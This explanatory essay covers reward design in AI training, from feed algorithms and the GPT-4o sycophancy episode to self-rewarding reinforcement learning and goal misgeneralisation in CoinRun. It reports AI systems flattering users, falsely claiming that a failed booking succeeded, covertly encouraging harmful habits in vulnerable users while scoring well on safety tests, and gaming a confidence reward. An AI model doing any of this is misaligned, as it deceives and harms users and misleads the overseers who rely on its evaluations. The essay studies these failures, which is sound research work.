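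The Twitter audit recorded what the ranking selected at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changed anyone. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly gave active American users either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The experiment had nearly 5,000 participants, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the site more and moved towards conservative positions on some questions. For example, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports a rise of 5.5 percentage points in the share who found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

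Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The experiment therefore measured a fairly lasting change in users, but it does not show that X's ranking had been *rewarded* for causing that change. Engagement and opinions both changed, but the new opinions may not have increased engagement. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change detectably. An experiment on the incentive itself would have to show that rankings which change opinions more also do better when the company chooses between rankings.

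### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The clearest public account of a reward going wrong in a deployed system is OpenAI's report on its own update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

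OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought each change had looked beneficial by itself, but believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

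$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

and flattery wins once w passes one third. With w at 25%, a change that adds five percentage points to it leaves honesty ahead. Two such changes bring it to 35%, and training starts to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. User ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the measures in the test, so the test was poorly suited to detecting that people were approving of the wrong thing. The experts'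 unease was a more independent check, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to it.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift, alongside other changes involving memory and fresher data. The company published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so its explanation is an informed guess, although the model's behaviour is well established. Nothing in the account suggests that the model was trying to make people dependent on it. Training made highly rated responses more likely, which would produce flattery whether or not anything in the model represented the user's reaction.

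### Ratings from people who can be influenced

Because their users were simulated, Williams, Carroll and colleagues could run the comparison that OpenAI did not publish (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly retrained a small model, which already had safety training, on good and bad ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Admitting the failure tends to earn a bad rating. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

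In another setting, which resembles therapy, some simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent. It encouraged their harmful habits but gave everyone else sensible advice, so the harm would barely show in an average over all users.

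Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety evaluations, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

Williams and colleagues also let the models write private reasoning before they replied. Some of it looked like a strategy for manipulating the user, but more often the models made excuses for the behaviour that training had rewarded. A model's written explanation is therefore doubtful evidence of a motive. The experimenters decided how the simulated users would react, so the results show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are.

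In January 2026, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it was distorting their beliefs, values or actions. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports a sample of 1.5 million conversations, with signs of distorted beliefs about reality in about one in 1,300 and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Conversations with more potential for such distortion received higher approval ratings, though The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* notes that the pattern reversed in some cases.

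The potential for harm also became more common over the period studied. The data don't show that training on approval caused the increase. The people using Claude may have changed, or may have brought it more personal problems. Given the correlation, a developer who rewarded these ratings directly would, on average, reward some of the conversations that most deserve concern.

### Whose preferences define the reward?

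So far, it has been fairly easy to say what went wrong, because the users would presumably object to being deceived or flattered. It is harder when a user has changed and is happy about it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health might be easier than continuing to encourage her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, although her earlier self would be horrified.

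Alice's satisfaction is a poor standard for the assistant because the assistant can change what satisfies her, whereas TD-Gammon's evaluation was tied to winning under rules the program couldn't alter.

To make the problem exact, Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function depend on a mental state θ, which the system's actions can change. The total reward then has a gap in it:

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

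The designer still has to say *which* θ judges each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Whose preferences judge a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at that moment | Rewards turning people into users who are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Gives no weight to the person's earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Locks in views that the person would have outgrown |
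| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up improvements the system could have brought, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The person now, with no regard for later steps | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
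| Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose feed could turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The ordinary Bob rates seeing conspiracy theories at −100, and the converted Bob rates it at +100. Suppose showing nothing scores zero. If Bob's preferences at each moment set the score, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. If the final Bob's preferences set the score for every step, one step is enough to favour converting him. The researchers liken this to training language models on people's ratings of finished responses.

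Judging outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out as an ordinary reader. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Using initial preferences as the standard also does not always remove the reason to change someone. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, although by then he rates every step at −10.

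Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't settle the matter either. In its first response to its problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where influence does harm that eventually lowers the ratings. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, because clickbait that gets clicks now loses users' trust later. But a longer horizon also gives slow influence time to increase reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person can move from one mental state to another but not back. If the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged one ever could, a system judged by the person at each moment has an incentive to bring about the change, provided it looks far enough ahead. Judged this way, Alice's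 assistant also succeeds in the long term.

The last answer in the table is the safest, since every version of the person has a veto. For Bob, whose two versions disagree completely, it permits only inaction. A tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to change people, could be blocked in the same way, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system with no unanimously acceptable action may not be worth building. This seems too strict as a general rule, because someone's worst possible future self could veto the help that would keep them from becoming that person.

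Carroll and colleagues also point out that no one can identify bad influence from the numbers alone. If Bob's figures described running, which he hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the mathematics would be identical, but many people would want the system to encourage him. The two cases differ partly in how the change comes about and whether Bob would accept being changed in that way. A reward function that scores only what happens within each mental state leaves out both factors. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions also score the move from one mental state to another. Bob could then object to being flattered into a new opinion but accept being argued into one. However, a system able to change his other preferences might also be able to change which kinds of influence he accepts.

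## Language models that supply their own reward

Developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences usually first fit a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate network is unnecessary, because a trained language model already implies a reward for every answer it could give. Other researchers have since replaced human preferences with rewards for a model's confidence or for consistency among its answers. Both kinds of reward often raise scores in mathematics, but for some models, random rewards do too.

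### The reward a trained model implies

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y is π(y|x), the probability of the whole answer given the prompt x.

In the two-stage method, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, which is normally the model as it was before this training began:

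$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

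The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Anyone with both models can calculate the first term. The second depends only on the prompt, but calculating it would require a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by comparing two answers to the same prompt. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers the first answer with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The second term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in r₁ − r₂.

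For example, let β be 0.1 and suppose the two models give these log probabilities:

| | Trained model | Reference model | Implied reward, without the prompt's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | −20 | −25 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Second answer | −30 | −28 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 |

The difference is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the two models together imply that a person would prefer the first answer about 67% of the time. The trained model is about 22,000 times as likely to write the first answer as the second, but the reference model was already 20 times as likely to do so. The implied reward depends on how training changed these odds, with the change scaled down by β.

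Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model until these implied probabilities fit people's recorded choices. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. In the example, it is 0.40 if the person chose the first answer and 1.10 if they chose the second, and the update is larger in the second case because the model ranks the pair wrongly. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement-learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising texts and answering single questions.

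### What this reward can and cannot tell us

The implied reward can be used to compare answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts, because adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. An implied reward of 0.5 for a poem and 0.2 for some medical advice therefore doesn't make the poem the better answer. This limitation doesn't hinder DPO's training, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of the form DPO uses.

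The loss can also be low when the model has become less likely to give the preferred answer. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the preferred answer in the example from −25 to −27, and that of the other answer from −28 to −37. The implied rewards are then −0.2 and −0.9. The difference is still 0.7, so the loss is the same.

One can calculate an implied reward for any two models, even if nobody trained either of them on preferences. For example, comparing a model with a copy trained on a thousand extra cookbooks gives an implied reward for recipes. A similar problem arose with the can-collecting robot, whose behaviour was optimal for many different reward functions. The formula recovers the reward that a model *would* have been maximising if its training had solved the penalised problem exactly. Whether that reward means anything depends on where the training signal came from.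 In DPO, the reward is based on people's choices, including their mistaken approval of things like flattery.

### Rewarding confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, a method for training models without a reward from outside the model. Intuitor builds on a common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program scores each one, normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

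Intuitor scores an answer by the model's own *self-certainty*, which measures how far its predictions were from treating all tokens as equally likely:

$$u(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\; p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here V is the set of all tokens, |y| is the length of the answer, and p is the probability of token j given the prompt and the answer so far. With only two tokens, a 50–50 prediction would score 0, a 90–10 prediction 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction 1.61. The method relies on language models tending to be more confident when they are right.

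Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 7,500 competition problems with seven answers to each. For the version with 3 billion parameters, they report these percentages of correct answers:

| Reward in training | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Questions about code (CRUXEval) |
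|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics. It worked better on code, although the training problems contained none. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the reward covers the reasoning as well as the result, which encourages longer explanations.

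The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an even larger gain in its score on the word problems, from 0.2% to 71.1%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to give an answer at all, because before training the model had mostly responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

One experiment compared two ways of measuring confidence. In the first, the model being trained scored its own answers, so the scorer changed as the model did. In the second, a frozen copy of the original model scored them. Training with the changing scorer stayed stable for the length of the experiment. With the frozen scorer, the model had learned after about 100 updates to append a different, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its confidence score, and accuracy collapsed. The frozen scorer was fixed and separate from the model being trained, but that didn't prevent the failure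 because its score didn't depend on whether the answer was right.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward agreement instead of confidence. The abbreviation stands for test-time reinforcement learning, since the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
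2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and finds the most common one.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 to every answer with that result and 0 to the others.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the answers, and the next step holds a new vote.

Zuo and colleagues tested this on mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and for a general model from Meta's Llama family:

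| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 → 40.2 | 4.6 → 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 → 68.1 | 23.3 → 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 → 27.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and scatters its other attempts over many wrong answers, the majority vote picks the right answer, and training can raise the model's accuracy on that question to nearly 100%. Training can also take a model past the accuracy of its original majority votes. On the AMC questions, a smaller Qwen model's final average score was more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score, because better answers led to better votes.

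The model improved on AIME even though the vote was at first right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does as long as it differs from the wrong answer that won the vote.

This statistic offers limited reassurance, because most rewards can be correct even when the update strengthens only a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and ten attempts produce 12 twice, 15 once and seven other answers once each. The vote picks 12. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, all of them zeros for wrong answers. After GRPO standardises the rewards, each answer of 12 gets +2 and every other answer, including 15, gets −0.5. The improvement on AIME must have come from questions on which the vote was right, or from changes on one question that happened to help on others.

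TTRL helped less when the questions were harder for the model. The smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500 and 17 points on the hardest.

### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when voting continues. Let p be the share of attempts that give the leading answer. If each update solved the same penalised problem as before, with the current model as the reference, the share would become

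$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Suppose one answer starts with 40% of the attempts and another with 30%, and various others share the remaining 30%. With β = 1, a value that keeps the steps small enough to follow, the shares change like this:

| Updates | Leading answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% |

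The model's accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 99% if the leading answer is right, but falls from 30% to 0.5% if the second answer is right. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.99 in both cases because it equals the leading answer's share. A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward whether or not that answer is right, much as a checkers program can make its evaluations consistent by giving every position the same value.

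Real updates move only part of the way, so the process takes more than five steps. He et al. prove that the leading answer still reaches 100% if it keeps winning the vote and every update raises its share.

The mistake also becomes harder to undo. With the correct answer's probability at 0.5%, there is a 73% chance that none of the next 64 attempts will contain it, and training cannot strengthen an answer that never appears. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes monitoring each question for warning signs that need no answer key, including the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the leading answer has recently changed. Frequent changes are a good reason to distrust the vote. But the shares in the table are the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong, so neither measure would flag a steady majority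 for a wrong answer.

Wrong majorities are quite likely on hard problems, where many attempts can share one misconception. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most frequent answer may reflect a systematic bias, and that majority voting discards the other information in the attempts.

### Random rewards

The gains from confidence and voting seem to show that a model's own judgement is a useful guide to correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, cast doubt on this by trying rewards that are no guide at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards, and measured the change on MATH-500:

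| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer condition used only the training questions on which the model's majority vote was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched the vote. The coin-toss condition gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward. Other probabilities, down to one in a thousand, worked about as well but at different speeds. A probability of zero left the model unchanged, because every answer scored the same and GRPO learns only from differences between scores.

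Most of the 27.1 points that the model gained from voting are therefore not evidence that the votes were informative. Random rewards add no knowledge of mathematics, so the model must already have been able to answer these questions, and training made it do so more often. Shao and colleagues found that the model wrote Python-style code more often after training, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share with code was around 90% or higher.

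The increased use of code explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracy, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted the overall score by about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have lifted it by 11 to 12. The other 10 points or so must have come from something else, such as fewer mistakes in the answers that used code.

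### Why random rewards help some models

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards have a net effect on a model's habits because of *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the effects should cancel, because random rewards would strengthen each habit as often as they weaken it.

Clipping typically limits the change in a token's probability to 20% of its starting value in either direction. A token that starts at 10% can fall to 8% or rise to 12%. A token that starts at 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore limit how far a very common token's probability falls, but not how far it rises. Over many random updates, the model does even more often what it already did most of the time.

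If this is right, the outcome depends on whether a model's existing habits are good. Writing in code helped the Qwen mathematics models. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that these families have different habits because they first learned from different text. In their tests, TTRL also often failed outside the Qwen family, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor worked on Llama and OLMo models too, and that random rewards made training collapse in their set-up.

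*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation. It argues instead that stronger models benefit from random rewards because they write few wrong answers, so the rewards rarely strengthen one.

A rival explanation is that the test questions had leaked. MATH-500 is public, and a model may have seen its problems and solutions in its pretraining text. Training that only made such a model more decisive could then bring out memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contaminated test data make such results unreliable. Shao and colleagues' own figures give this some support. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models' training text, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.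 Both tests are small, however, and Shao and colleagues call the results noisy.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling an answer. It assumes that a question had leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This weakens the evidence, because a model that had started to reason better would also correct its wrong answers.

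The measured gains may also be too large because the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement-learning papers on these grounds, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes gives it a high score before training. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore be achievable without training.

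Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the leakage explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems. They used saved copies of an OLMo-2 model from different points in its original training. One copy came from the end of the main stage, when the model had learned mostly from web pages. The other came from shortly after the start of a later stage with more carefully chosen text. Both copies then trained on exactly the same answers with exactly the same random rewards, 16 times for each source of answers:

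| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation if the problems are new. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners, so something else about the later copy made it respond more. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A copy from later in the second stage rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run, though this training included no real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, it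 never passed 23%.

The best runs are misleading. One run took the later copy from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that group was 4.5 points, so most runs achieved little or made the model worse. Picking the best of 16 runs also requires marking a test, which reveals which answers are right, information the random rewards did not contain. A developer with only random rewards and no answer key could expect the average result.

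These explanations are compatible, since leakage could raise scores on public tests while training also strengthens useful habits that show up on new problems. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. Measured against that control, voting gains 5.7 points on MATH-500, rather than the 27.1 it gains over no training.

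### When internal feedback collapses

He and colleagues trained a model on internal rewards for much longer. They used a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 17,000 mathematics problems, with majority voting and four measures of confidence as rewards. At first, majority voting worked about as well as training on correct answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as the calculation for a wrong majority would suggest. Changing the settings affected the timing of this decline but almost never prevented it. With the most stable combination they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

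The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined most slowly with voting and self-certainty, which Intuitor uses. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities and shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens together have a probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, since a phrase it has already written several times is easy to predict.

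He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether that answer was right or wrong. Only three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Training on wrong answers could still improve performance on other problems. In one test, the researchers trained the model on 32 problems where its majority vote was almost always wrong. The votes stayed wrong, but the model's scores on AIME and AMC problems rose. The model could not have learned correct answers from the 32 problems, so the gain supports the view that training strengthens general habits.

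Accuracy stayed stable through 600 steps when the training set had 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when it had 512 or more. He and colleagues think a small set lets the model memorise its own answers without changing much else. This may be why TTRL looked so stable, since its tests contain few questions. Their own run on 40 AMC problems did not collapse either.

The time to collapse also varies between models. He and colleagues define the *model collapse step* as the step at which fewer than 1% of the internal rewards match those that an answer key would give. Among seven models, it ranged from 14 to 195, and models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. Measuring the collapse step takes less than a fifth of the computing that a full comparison does. He and colleagues also say that measuring it needs no correct answers, but their definition seems to contradict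 this, because checking the match requires an answer key.

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) dispute that collapse is inevitable and attribute it to the use of a single internal reward. They combine two rewards, add a penalty to keep training stable, and report results close to those of training on correct answers in both mathematics and programming. They call their method collapse-resistant. Two different rewards are harder to satisfy with a single shortcut, such as repetition, but both still come from the model, so a confident and consistent mistake could score well on each. The experiments by He and colleagues don't settle whether collapse is inevitable, because they tested each reward separately and did most of the long runs on one small model.

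### What an outside check adds

A check prevents this kind of collapse if its result depends on whether the answer is right and not on how confident the model is. An answer key meets this condition, but someone has to write it. For some tasks, a computer can check a solution that it would struggle to find. It can run a program against a set of tests, confirm each line of a formal proof, or test a proposed integral by evaluating it at a few points. As He and colleagues put it, such a checker doesn't get worse as the model gets better.

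*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check of this kind to voting. It shows that without a check, a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, as in the example where the wrong answer started at 40%. When a tool verifies the answers, the correct one can win even though fewer attempts produced it. In the example, removing the wrong answer's votes at the start would leave the correct answer ahead with 30%, and the same rule would then strengthen it instead of driving it out.

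He and colleagues also tried having the model check its own solutions in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3, 5 and 9 can make 24 as 3 × 5 + 9. Finding the expression can take many attempts, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. The model wrote solutions and then judged them in response to a separate prompt, and its judgment was the reward.

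This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200, the model found incorrect solutions that its own check wrongly accepted, so its verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with both of the checking prompts that He and colleagues tried. The base version learned with only one of them, so even a check this simple depends on whether the model can carry it out.

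## The CoinRun agent: one reward and several goals that fit it

A reward can be right every time and still not determine which goal an agent learns to pursue. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left-hand end of a level and tries to reach a coin without touching monsters or lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

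### A moved coin

The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels. The layouts varied, so memorising moves would not work, but the coin was always beside the wall at the far right. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level therefore earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin was at a random spot somewhere the agent could reach.

The agent still dodged obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can effectively pursue a very bad outcome.

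*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested its agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, collected it in 55.5%, because coins often lie on the way. The 3.6-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

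Varying the coin's position during training largely prevents this. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in 55% of those levels, it loses only 0.9% of the available reward (0.02 × 0.45), so a very small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

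Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom were at the company Aligned AI, tried to correct the agent without any rewards from the new levels. Their program used unlabelled images from 50 of those levels to produce two guesses about the true reward, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two collected the coin in 65.4% of the levels. When a person chose the right guess and the agent trained on it, it collected the coin in 71.7%. The person's choice supplied one bit of information, the same amount as the sign of the piece advantage in Samuel's checkers program. The method is proprietary, and this was a single test by the team that presented it.

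### When the exceptions are rare

A few unusual levels don't always help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a mouse that gets a reward for finding cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese lies elsewhere in a share α of the training levels, and no level offers more than 1 point. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most α points per level on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the corner-running policy. This proves only that goal misgeneralisation is possible under these conditions.

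Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between what the best policy would earn in a level and what the agent's policy earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.01 in ordinary training. An ideal adversary would show it only that 1%, where its regret could be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best policy on any mixture of the levels.

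Practical methods only approximate this. In two of three simulated worlds, ordinary training misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels separated the true goal from its substitute. In the third, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods usually worked with a smaller share of such levels, and the strongest worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But that result relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward in each level. When the method used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in one world.

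All of these methods also need a way to produce the unusual levels and a reward that is correct in them. A designer who has never thought of moving the coin might not provide either.

### What decides which goal an agent learns

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same set of best policies in that environment. The reward then cannot favour either goal, so which one the agent acquires depends on how it learns.

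Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or give more frequent feedback. In another of their experiments, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. Training levels contained twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had apparently learned to pursue keys for their own sake, much as the best rewards for simulated foragers made opening boxes worthwhile even without food.

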